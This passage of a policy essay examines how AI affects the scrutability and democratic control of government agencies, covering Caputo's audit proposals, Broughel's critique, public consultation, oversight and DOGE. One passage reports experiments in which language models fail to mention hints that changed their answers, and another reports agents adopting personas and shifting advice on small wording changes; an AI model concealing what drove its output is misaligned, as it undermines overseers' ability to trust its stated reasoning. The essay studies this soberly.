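Outsiders need to understand the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind an agency's decision (decisional scrutability) and to be able to tell easily which official or body made it (responsibility scrutability). Caputo reads the Supreme Court's recent rulings against agencies as attempts to restore one or the other. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told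 judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) gave people facing certain financial penalties a right to a jury. On 29 June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter* let the president dismiss the heads of almost every independent agency, partly on the reasoning that voters would know "whom to blame".

The Court sided with agencies in two cases from 2025, when it might have ruled against them if it simply disliked them. In *Seven County*, it told judges to defer to agencies on how widely to study environmental effects, and in *Consumers' Research*, it upheld a broad grant of power from Congress. *Seven County* is weak evidence that the Court isn't simply hostile to agencies, because the winners wanted to build a railway for crude oil, and a Court that favours business would have sided with them anyway. *Consumers' Research* is better evidence. Caputo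 accepts that partisanship may also play a part.

On this account, the Court identifies the problem correctly but chooses the wrong remedy, because taking a technical question away from an agency doesn't make it less technical. *Slaughter* helps only with responsibility. If the president controls the disability agency, voters know whom to blame for its decisions, but Carl still doesn't know why it refused him.

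### A dossier on the model

Caputo would let agencies remain complicated but make them easier to check. Suppose the invented disability agency, which receives 100,000 applications a year, has replaced its benefit tiers with a language model's assessment of each person.

The agency would have to compile a Model and System Dossier, which would become part of the record that courts review. The dossier would cover what the model decides, whether officials review every result and how often they overrule it. It would also describe the data, the error rates for different groups of applicants, deliberate attempts to make the model fail, and the plan for detecting any decline in the model's performance. It would list every change, the people responsible, and what the supplier refuses to disclose and why. The scholars who lost their humanities grants would have benefited from such a rule, because the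 government's first version of the record didn't mention AI.

Carl's lawyer could look up the error rate for people of his age or with his condition. But a dossier covers only the groups that somebody thought to test. If the agency tested only for age, sex and race, the dossier would not show a bias against short medical letters.

### When a new version is a new rule

Caputo's second proposal, the material-model-change trigger, would require a public process, such as consultation, for material updates. An update is material if it substantially changes how many people the agency approves, which factors drive the decisions, how particular groups fare, or the system's basic design. Because most of these tests concern effects, rewriting a prompt could count as a material update, just as replacing the model could.

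The approval rate alone would be a poor test. Suppose the old and new versions each approve 60,000 of 100,000 applicants, but the new one refuses 5,000 people the old one approved and approves 5,000 the old one refused. One applicant in ten then gets a different answer. The agency would discover this by running both versions on the same files. It should also run the old version twice, to see how many of those differences are random.

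An agency could also avoid the trigger by splitting a large change into small ones. With a threshold of 2 percentage points, six updates that each lower the approval rate by 1.5 points would never set it off, but together they would lower the rate from 60 to 51 percent, and 9,000 fewer people would get support. To prevent this, the law could require each version to be compared with the last one that went through public process.

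The amount of process a material change requires is less clear. Caputo describes a fairly light duty to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. But Caputo also argues that when an agency changes the standard it actually applies, it amends its rule, and so should follow the ordinary procedure for amending rules. Caputo needs this stronger claim because the Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that judges cannot require more consultation than the statute does. The light duty might take a week to meet, while the ordinary procedure could leave an agency using a faulty model for a year as it consults on the repair.

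### Trusting the audit instead of the agency

Under the third proposal, deference to audit, judges would presume that the technical side of an agency's decisions was reasonable if the agency had tested its system properly by producing the dossier, monitoring the model and obtaining independent verification. The auditors would include a unit inside the agency, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), and a central office for the most important systems. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw that the audit missed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general.

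This is reasonable for judges but hard on Carl, who has only one file, because the flaw that harmed him shows up only across thousands. Caputo would let challengers' experts see a supplier's secrets under a court's protection, which helps people who can afford experts. Giving outside groups a right to run their own test files through the system would help more, because they could find out whether long letters do better than short ones without knowing how the model was designed.

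The proposal fails unless the cost of audits rises more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Caputo concedes that if both rise at the same rate, the dossier is just more paperwork. In the earlier cost example, the switch to AI kept its advantage only if it added no more than £33 a case to overseers' costs. If a full audit costs £2 million, it adds £20 a case for an agency with 100,000 cases. A material change that requires a second audit in the same year would raise that to £40 and eliminate the advantage. An agency with 10,000 cases would pay £200 a case for a single audit, so it would have to share a system and an audit with other agencies, and they would all be exposed to the same faults.

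A more basic difficulty is that an agency loses its fairly definite criteria when it drops its tiers. Caputo expects AI to be easiest to oversee where an agency applies such criteria to large numbers of people. In the article's own example of a good refusal letter, the agency explains that the medical evidence doesn't rule out "sedentary work", one of the categories in the American disability grid. Whether Ana, who can walk 60 metres but then has to lie down all day, should get more help than Carl, who can walk 45, is a question of values, and Caputo warns against "value laundering", in which software hides such choices. Agencies would have to state these choices in the record. But an agency that records that lasting exhaustion counts for more than walking distance, and by how much, has begun to write tiers again.

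### Broughel's reply

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) doubts that agencies would use better tools to pursue better goals. He was answering a shorter essay in which Caputo argued that AI could improve bureaucracy. Broughel objects that the essay explains how an agency might produce better reasoning but leaves out what its officials want. If their incentives stay the same, AI may give them more persuasive justifications for decisions they would have made anyway.

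Broughel also questions whether the reasoning an agency displays is the reasoning it used. Experiments on language models give this some support, since models often fail to mention a hint that changed their answer. The legal proposal is less vulnerable to this problem than the essay is, because an audit can test what a model does without relying on what it writes, but officials could still choose easy tests.

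The most original part of the reply concerns public comments. American agencies must invite comments on a proposed rule and answer the significant ones. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive change. Writing a detailed comment used to require expertise and perhaps a lawyer, so a good one suggested that its sender had a stake in the rule and something to say about it. Broughel expects AI to destroy that signal by making expert-sounding text easy to produce.

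People abused the public comment system well before language models could write the comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Nearly 18 million were fake, according to an investigation by New York's attorney general that Arbel (2021) reported. The broadband industry was responsible for about 8.5 million of the fakes and a 19-year-old student for 7.7 million, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*

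Agencies have long given mass letters little weight, so those fakes may have done limited harm. Fake detailed comments could do more. Suppose reading a comment costs an agency £50, and an informed comment is worth £100 to it. If 800 out of 1,000 comments are informed, the average comment is worth £80 and the agency reads them all. If AI adds 19,000 empty ones, the average falls to £4, so the agency stops reading them and informed people stop writing. Broughel compares this with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so sellers of good cars withdraw.

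But AI also makes reading cheaper. If a model can read a comment for £1, comments with an average value of £4 are worth reading. The model can't verify from the text alone that a factory took the measurements it reports, so the agency would need evidence as well as argument. Caputo would also have agencies confirm that each comment comes from a real person, and treat duplicates as a sign of public feeling but not as independent evidence.

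In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo concedes that agencies might use AI for "scrutability theater" and that legal reforms are probably necessary. Caputo's main answer is that Congress, courts and the public could use powerful AI to examine agencies' decisions directly, which would give officials a reason to behave better. That is plausible where officials expect somebody to read everything they write, but it works less well where the agency controls access to the files or the reader cannot impose consequences.

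Citizens have begun to use AI this way without waiting for reforms. In August 2026 *The Economist* warned that AI-written complaints and appeals would overwhelm the British state. Farrell (2026), in *The downside of robot solutionism*, likened the magazine to a comic-book consultant who answers complex problems with even more complex solutions. The trouble and expense of appealing used to deter many people with weak cases, but it also deterred people with strong ones, so the state should have been hearing some of the extra complaints all along.

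### Consultation that changes nothing

An agency could instead let people object before it adopts a system. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, try to explain why such consultation so often has no effect. Drawing on 22 public documents about three American systems, they describe a "legibility trap", in which an agency can account only for what it records, and it chooses the categories for recording people's views before it meets them. A worry about data security fits those categories, but a demand not to use the system at all usually doesn't.

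Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used software to score families when somebody reports suspected child maltreatment. The county said community engagement had been a priority and mentioned six project meetings. Its evaluation shows that the people it consulted were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents shows the families taking part. The documents also don't record the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child, even as something the county considered and rejected.

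Detroit's police began using facial recognition under a 2017 contract, and neither the public nor the city council had a say in it. At a council meeting in September 2020, the campaigner Tawana Petty objected that mostly white cities were banning a racially biased technology that Detroit was using on Black residents. One councillor answered that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. In 2021 the council passed an ordinance requiring a hearing and a vote on new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

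Allegheny is much better evidence for the trap than Detroit, because the people with most to lose in Allegheny are missing from the record altogether. Detroit's councillors heard a demand to stop and voted it down. That was a political defeat, and it doesn't show that the record had no place for the demand.

Before Oakland, California, acquires surveillance technology, its city council must consider a privacy commission's advice and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit Oakland's relative success to four features: a power to refuse that the law created in advance, a body independent of the police, a burden of proof that falls on the city, and yearly reports. But the commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the city had withheld documents it requested.

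Pandey and Saxena say they would be wrong if even one well-designed consultation gave a community genuine control over a public AI system in use, with no outside legal authority behind it. They found no such consultation in the studies they reviewed. Critics could still argue about what counts as "genuine", and three cases are too few to show how common the trap is.

The trap applies directly to Caputo's plan for software that helps people write comments and then groups them by issue. Somebody who wants to keep the benefit tiers might be asked which piece of evidence they dispute, though Caputo would keep a free-text box. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* proposes more, including summaries that preserve disagreement and that people can trace and contest. Both proposals would improve the record, but Oakland's experience suggests a record matters most when somebody outside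 the agency can use it to say no to the agency.

### Three simpler duties

Legislators could also choose duties that don't require a court to assess a technical audit. The table compares these duties with the full set in Caputo's plan, showing which of the five uses overseers make of standard categories each would restore.

| Duty | Compare cases | Count and sample | Trace who decided | Know the rule in advance | Contest and organise |
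|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dossier, change trigger and audit | For groups tested | Yes | Yes | Major changes only | With expert help |
| Reporting in fixed categories | Within a category | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Public register of algorithms | No | Systems, not cases | Partly | Only that a tool exists | Against the tool |
| Limits on bad outcomes | For groups measured | Yes | Only the agency's head | No | If it breaks a limit |

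**Reporting in fixed categories.** The disability agency could decide cases however it liked but would have to report the results by tier. Suppose one tier contains 4,000 people who can't walk 50 metres, and each used to get 20 hours of care a week. With individual assessment the average is still 20, but some get 35 hours and others, including Carl, get nothing. The report would have to give the spread as well as the average, because the average hasn't changed. Carl and everyone else near the bottom of the tier could then ask why they get less than the typical 20 hours.

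This is fairly cheap, at about £5 a case on the figures used earlier, if a model sorts the files and people check a sample. The weakness is that the agency can always reply that people within a tier differ, which is why it stopped using tiers. The railway accounts were stronger because Congress banned companies from keeping any others. An organisation that reports in categories it doesn't use has little reason to sort people carefully, and it has an incentive to sort them in a way that makes it look good. It would help if a nurse recorded each person's tier before the model saw the file.

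**Public registers.** Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, created in 2022, gives public bodies a standard form for publishing how and why they use an algorithm. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 published records by May 2025. Of these, 53 came from the previous 12 months, which leaves about six from the scheme's first two years or so, when publication was largely voluntary. Ministers then made publication compulsory for central government. According to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025), departments published almost 30 records in two months, and the government also added the duty to its rules on technology spending.

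By the end of 2025, departments had met their target of publishing a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March that year. OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* puts the total at 125, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* counts 136 records from 73 bodies. This is real progress, but the target doesn't cover tools that departments failed to identify. The American total of 3,611 can't show how many are missing, because the British register covers only tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, as a minister explained to Parliament in Murray's *Government Departments* (2026).

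The main burden is staff time. Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* describes departments having to sift through large amounts of data to comply. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the duty covers departments and public-facing agencies but is only a recommendation for the rest of the public sector. A local council that used a model to allocate home care would not have to register the model.

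Bodies may also leave out information that would harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or allow people to game the system, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The gaming exemption conflicts with giving people notice of the rule. If the disability agency announced that longer medical letters do better, it would tell applicants something they deserve to know, but it would also encourage doctors to pad their letters.

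The simplest legal limit on bad outcomes would penalise an agency for getting too many cases wrong, however it decides them. Broughel wants reforms that make agencies answer for results. *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes from their use of AI* (Sill, 2026) also argues for enforceable accountability, combined with clear rules and human oversight.

Suppose an independent panel decides the blind sample of 1,000 cases suggested earlier, at a cost of £2 for each of the agency's cases, and the agency breaks the law if it got more than 3 percent of the sample wrong. An agency that gets 2 percent of all its cases wrong would pass about 99 times in 100, and one that gets 4 percent wrong would fail more than nine times in ten.

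But the law would have to define a wrong decision. Without tiers to put people in wrongly, a decision is wrong when the panel disagrees with it, and if two equally careful panels would disagree on 10 percent of the files, a limit of 3 percent makes no sense. An agency could also avoid wrongful refusals by approving nearly everybody, so the law would need a second limit, on wrongful approvals. Setting the two limits means deciding how many people to refuse by mistake in order to save money. Legislators would make that choice in public, while now it may be hidden in a model. An agency exactly at the limit would still get 3,000 cases a year wrong, and this duty would give the people concerned no remedy.

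Even with all these duties in place, Carl wouldn't know before he applied what he had to prove. A legislature could fix that by keeping the old tiers as a guaranteed minimum. Anyone who can't walk 50 metres would get at least 20 hours of care a week, and the model could only add to that. Carl would then have to prove only that he can't walk that far. Ana, whom the old rule excluded, could still get help through an individual assessment. The guarantee would cost money whenever the model was right that somebody needed less. If the model would have given 1,500 of the 4,000 people in that tier an average of 14 hours, the minimum would add 9,000 hours of care a week.

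## What happens to democratic control?

Standard categories let a legislature specify who is entitled to a service, for example by promising 20 hours of home care to everyone who can't walk 50 metres. Legislators rarely decide individual cases. They give officials instructions about classes of people, and later check totals for the same classes to see whether the officials obeyed.

### How a legislature steers

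In 1989 the US Congress required states to offer Medicaid to pregnant women and to children under six with family incomes up to 133 percent of the poverty line. Congress could move that boundary by writing one sentence, and anyone could later ask a state how many four-year-olds just below the income limit it had enrolled. Legislators tend to write this sort of detail into law when they doubt that an agency will follow their wishes, according to research reviewed by Hall and Miler (2008). If Congress had instead told agencies to help the families in greatest need and let them use a model to weigh those needs, a member who wanted more for toddlers would have had no age or income limit to change.

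Budget categories similarly let a legislature see whether its money was spent as it voted. If it votes £300 million for home care, £100 million for equipment and £100 million for transport, and only £250 million reaches home care, the accounts show the shortfall. If it votes £500 million for whatever each disabled person needs, officials can move the same £50 million without breaking any instruction. In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that the health department had unlawfully withheld money for Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children. It could make that finding because Congress had given Head Start its own sum. Detecting a breach doesn't ensure that the money is spent, though. Two months later the Supreme Court let the administration hold back about $4 billion of foreign aid that Congress had also voted for.

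Some laws rely on official statistics. Social Security payments rise automatically each year with consumer prices, which statisticians have long measured by recording marked prices in shops. At a Safeway with five prices for the same eggs, a pensioner's increase would depend slightly on which price the statistician recorded. This looks fixable, because shops could give statisticians records of what customers actually paid.

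### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways Congress can watch agencies. In "police patrols", members look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With "fire alarms", they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups notice problems and complain. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, lists access to information, the right to sue and help with collective action as parts of the fire-alarm system.

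McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress prefer alarms to patrols, because outsiders do most of the watching and members get the credit for helping. A Congress that seemed to neglect its agencies might therefore control them well. The theory probably understates how much Congress patrols, because Congress holds many hearings that no complaint prompted.

Individual handling weakens alarms much more. Suppose a legislature has 500 members and the invented disability agency has 100,000 claimants, or 200 per member. If the agency cuts care for the 4,000 people in one tier and a quarter of them write to their representative, each member gets an average of two letters about the same rule, which is a good reason to ask a colleague whether they have had any too.

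Now suppose there are no tiers, and a new version of the agency's model cuts care for the same 4,000 people by different amounts and with differently worded reasons. Each member still gets two letters. But if an office normally gets ten letters a year about this agency, on all sorts of subjects, twelve would not look unusual, because twelve or more would arrive by chance in about three years out of ten.

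The legislature as a whole could still notice the increase. All the offices together would normally get 5,000 letters, give or take about 70, and this year they get 6,000. To see this, they would have to pool their constituents' letters, which often contain private medical details. A language model could help sort them. Parliaments are already trying such tools, and *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* mentions a model that the French government built to help Parliament consider amendments. But Farrell and Shalizi cite a warning from the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who finds that language models are good at grouping public comments into broad patterns and bad at spotting rare, unexpected ones. A model might therefore miss the first letter about a new problem.

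Pooling also detects only changes. An agency that had always treated those 4,000 people badly would generate 6,000 letters every year, and everybody would think that was normal.

Police-patrol oversight, in which legislators look for problems themselves, suffers less from the loss of standard categories than oversight that relies on complaints. A committee can demand a random sample of files and have a model sort them, as an auditor would. But it needs access to the files and members who will spend time on a problem that no voter has raised, which, by McCubbins and Schwartz's reasoning, is the work legislators least want to do.

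### How an official class becomes a political one

The third part of the alarm, collective action, depends on people discovering that they have something in common. Sometimes they have something in common only because a statute put them in the same group. In 1995 the British Parliament decided to raise women's pension age from 60 to 65 in stages, according to date of birth, and in 2011 it sped up the change. Women born in the 1950s had not been a political group before, but in 2015 some of them founded Women Against State Pension Inequality. In 2024 the ombudsman found that the government had been too slow to tell them about the change and recommended compensation. The government refused that December.

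If an algorithm had given each woman a pension age based on her health and working life, some would have retired earlier than before. A woman who had to wait three more years might have had one friend who waited six more months and another who waited five more years, with a plausible explanation for each wait. The women would probably have struggled to campaign together, because they would have had no obvious shared complaint.

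The philosopher Ian Hacking, whom Farrell and Fourcade quote, called classifications of people "interactive" because knowing about them can change how people feel and behave. Caste, for example, existed before India's colonial census, but in 1901 census officials ranked castes by social standing, and caste associations began to petition for better places on the published list. By the 1911 census, officials in Bengal had received about 120 pounds of petitions.

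Groups also influence how the state classifies them. French engineers and salaried managers began to organise as *cadres* in the 1930s, to distinguish themselves from both workers and employers, and in the 1950s the national statistics office gave them a class of their own. Alain Desrosières, a historian of statistics who worked at that office, described official classes as both a product of such efforts and a tool for later ones. A union, for example, can use the statistics on a class to find out how many members it might have and what they earn. Farrell and Shalizi likewise argue that censuses and opinion surveys gave both rulers and the public a crude picture of large populations.

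### Coalitions without a category

People can also organise before any official category exists. In the spring of 2020, patients who had not recovered from Covid found each other online and began calling their condition "long Covid". The World Health Organization created a code for it that September.

AI agents might make this routine. Andy Hall's *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026) proposes giving every citizen an automated delegate. It would follow council and school board meetings, flag decisions that affect its owner, apply for unclaimed benefits, file public comments and track what elected representatives do between elections. Krier's bargaining agents already look for neighbours with a shared interest, so a political delegate presumably could too.

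Delegates that compare applicants' files could detect a difference in refusal rates even if few applicants had one. Suppose 2,000 of the agency's 100,000 applicants have short medical letters, and the model refuses 60 percent of them but only 40 percent of everyone else. If one applicant in twenty has such a delegate, the delegates can compare 100 people with short letters and 4,900 without. A gap of 20 points between groups of that size is about four times the usual chance variation, so the delegates could find it even while testing several hundred other explanations. If only 200 applicants in the whole country had short letters, the delegates would have ten cases, too few to detect the gap.

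Nobody has to define the category beforehand, but the delegates would still end up with one, "people whose doctors write short letters", and they would need it before a legislator could help them. The main promise of such agents is that ordinary people could make categories, which has mostly been a job for officials.

Whether the agents can be trusted with politics is less certain. In Hall's own experiments, small changes in the wording of shareholder proposals easily reversed an AI system's advice on how to vote. Agents given repetitive, grinding work were more likely to adopt the persona of an aggrieved Marxist. When Hall asked a group of agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they got almost nothing done. The company that supplies the model can also alter a delegate at any time, which is a problem if the delegate's owner wants to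 complain about that company.

A more ambitious idea is a "digital twin", a model of one citizen that votes or answers consultations on that person's behalf. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, think it would be reasonable to use one as a proxy if it represented its owner's interests in 99 percent of cases. Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, object that research on using AI to aggregate opinions makes strong, often unstated assumptions about how democracy works. One such assumption is that people have their opinions before they meet. A twin trained in 2014 on a woman born in 1955 would not have reflected any view on pension inequality, because she had none until she heard from others.

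### A state that sees too much, or too little

Bullock, Hammond and Krier write about future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at every decision-making task. They use Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies occupy a narrow corridor between a state powerful enough to crush its citizens and one too weak to protect them. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

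A state that sees too much could use a model to watch every camera constantly and punish every small offence. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers do this all the time and the police mostly ignore it, but software made every rolling stop visible to the regulator. Bullock and colleagues worry that laws written for lenient enforcement would become oppressive if fully enforced, though they add that full enforcement may also force legislators to fix bad laws. Legislators would only face that pressure if everybody suffered under the same law.

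In the opposite case, companies, criminals and rich individuals get good AI before the government does. They could build financial structures and false identities too intricate for officials to follow, or hide these in the activity of billions of agents. Bullock and colleagues call the contest a "legibility arms race".

A government can also weaken itself by relying on private companies' technology. Nai Lee Kalema argues that this dependence has already left some public bodies less able to understand and oversee their own systems. After losing nearly 40 percent of its staff, the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, announced plans in April 2026 to automate a million hours of work a year (Transcend Media Service, 2026). That is the work of about 500 full-time employees. The agency originally had more than 10,000 staff, so the automation would make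 up for at most an eighth of the loss.

The two dangers could easily occur together, in a country whose government knows a great deal about its poor citizens and very little about its rich ones. In an example from Bullock and colleagues' paper, the American tax service audits an unusually high share of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, partly because their returns are simple enough for its old software to process. Bullock and colleagues hope that better AI will process the complicated returns of the wealthy instead. It may, but the wealthy will have AI too, and the tax service may not act on the offences it finds. In a field trial that the paper cites, a model flagged bogus firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the tax department had no clear procedure for following up.

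### Officials who delay, leak and refuse

Bullock and colleagues hope that AI will, among other benefits, convey the legislature's wishes to agencies without the distortion that now occurs as orders pass down the hierarchy. But it would presumably convey a leader's unlawful orders just as accurately.

Maria Nagawa, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026) that civil servants are a neglected source of democratic resilience. They can stall, leak documents or refuse to cooperate when politicians abuse their power, and they get away with it because politicians can't see everything officials do or think. AI is making officials easier to monitor. Governments hold more and more data on their staff, and software can combine records that used to sit in separate systems, so an illiberal leader could find and punish large numbers of supposedly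 disloyal officials. Nagawa wants the laws that protect officials' independence updated to address this threat.

In April 2025 Reuters reported that political appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that AI would scan staff messages for hostility to President Trump or Elon Musk. The agency denied it.

Leakers are rare, so such software, like the auditor's model, would flag mostly innocent people. If one official in a thousand leaks documents and the model is 95 percent accurate, about 98 percent of its flags will be wrong. L. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), describe this as a permanent dilemma for autocrats, who must choose between false alarms and missed threats while loyalists manipulate the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar manipulation in China's bureaucracy, where local officials have long doctored statistics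 to please their superiors and could learn to write documents that mislead a model.

A leader who wants obedience might be content with the software despite those limits. A court would throw out evidence that is wrong 98 times in 100, but such errors can serve the leader, because an official who knows that the software flags innocent people has even more reason to keep quiet.

There is also a reasonable case against the officials, since nobody elected them and a civil servant who stalls a cruel policy uses the same methods as one who stalls a popular reform. The safest forms of resistance put the dispute in front of somebody else, as when an official reports a suspected crime to an inspector or asks for a doubtful order in writing. Quiet delay can do a lot of good, but an overseer can't tell why the official delayed.

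### The idea behind DOGE

Farrell and Shalizi argue that people in AI circles often assume that a bureaucracy exists to carry out its leader's programme and that its main defect is that orders get lost on the way down. Anyone who also expects AGI soon can conclude that most officials are obstacles and will shortly be unnecessary. Farrell and Shalizi think this view has already done harm by helping to inspire DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Musk led informally in early 2025.

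One objection is that agencies seldom receive one clear programme to carry out. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration was supposed to both stimulate the economy and give the unemployed immediate help, and its staff had to choose between projects that did more of one or the other. Carrying out instructions more faithfully doesn't settle that choice, or whose orders count when Congress votes money for a programme that the president wants to close.

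Their evidence that the idea influenced DOGE is suggestive but weak. One of them asked somebody close to DOGE whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026, so most of those jobs would have to go anyway. They also quote Dean Ball, who later drafted most of the Trump administration's AI plan. Ball wrote in March 2025 that executives would soon be able to say "jump" and have millions of agents ask "how high", and connected this with the theory that the president should have undivided control of the executive branch. These sources show that the idea was circulating, but not that it influenced the people who made the decisions.

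DOGE's use of AI only partly fits the theory. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, ProPublica reported, a DOGE engineer used a language model to mark contracts as "munchable". The model read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. This and the use of ChatGPT on the humanities grants seem to reflect a belief that software can replace people who know the subject. But most of the job cuts did not need AI. Around 154,000 officials accepted an offer to resign with several months' pay.

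US government databases were kept separate partly because of old, inefficient technology and partly because Congress had deliberately limited sharing. Somebody who thinks of government as a chain of command would struggle to see the difference. In March 2025 the president ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. DOGE staff obtained access to tax, payment and Social Security systems. Separately, the tax service agreed to help immigration officers find people, and in August it gave them about 47,000 addresses. A federal judge held in November that much of this sharing was unlawful.

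In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell calls AI speculation one cause among several, and doubts that Russell Vought, the president's budget director, was reading futurist manifestos. Feeney (2025), in *What's the point of DOGE?*, found supporters and opponents equally unsure whether DOGE was meant to balance the budget, cut regulation, make offices efficient or attack the president's enemies. With so many possible motives, about the most anyone can claim is that AI speculation contributed to DOGE.

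Defenders of DOGE have better arguments than its record with contracts suggests. Samuel Hammond, one of Bullock's co-authors, set out a long-term case in the Foundation for American Innovation's *DOGEmaxing* (2025). Hammond thinks that libertarians who underfund public services end up with a bigger state, because governments then spend more to make up for the inefficiency. He thinks they should first use software to make core services work well, which would leave room for private platforms to take over other functions, as Uber did with taxi regulation. The plan is coherent, but DOGE mostly carried it out in the wrong order. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that DOGE may have made it harder for agencies to adopt AI by tying it to job cuts.

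Defenders of DOGE argue on democratic grounds that voters chose a president who promised to shrink the government, and officials shouldn't be able to stop him. Farrell replies that DOGE made government answer to the person at the top, whereas other reformers want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public. But voters can't remove officials as they can a president, so giving officials more freedom requires some other check. A stronger objection to the defence is that voters also elect Congress, which had voted for much of what DOGE cut.

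Merging data can also save money. Congress gave the Treasury temporary access to the government's full list of deaths, which prevented or recovered $31 million of improper payments in the first five months. That trial began under the previous administration, and Congress had specified the file, purpose and duration. *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) similarly argues that another administration could have used AI for translation, or for a first review of the documents in disability claims, where some 30,000 Americans a year die waiting for a decision.

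### Who can see whom

On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff read Social Security records on almost everyone in the country while a lawsuit over that access continued. The same day, it halted an order that would have made DOGE give documents to a watchdog group trying to establish whether freedom of information law applied to DOGE.

Neither order was about AI, but AI makes such a combination matter more. When officials had to read files one at a time, citizens had some protection because reading them all was too much work. A model can read them all. A study described in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* finds that AI can worsen authoritarian practices by "extending reach, reducing cost, and obscuring accountability". Citizens' legibility to the state can therefore rise quickly while the state's scrutability stays the same or falls.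 Citizens can buy the same models, but they can't use them on files they aren't allowed to see.

The imbalance comes more from law than from technology. Hammond's first essay on software and the state, from 2015, presented Estonia as an example. Estonia links its public databases and, for many of them, lets residents see which public bodies have consulted their records. A resident who finds an unexplained search can demand a reason, but the log doesn't show what the public body decided about other people.
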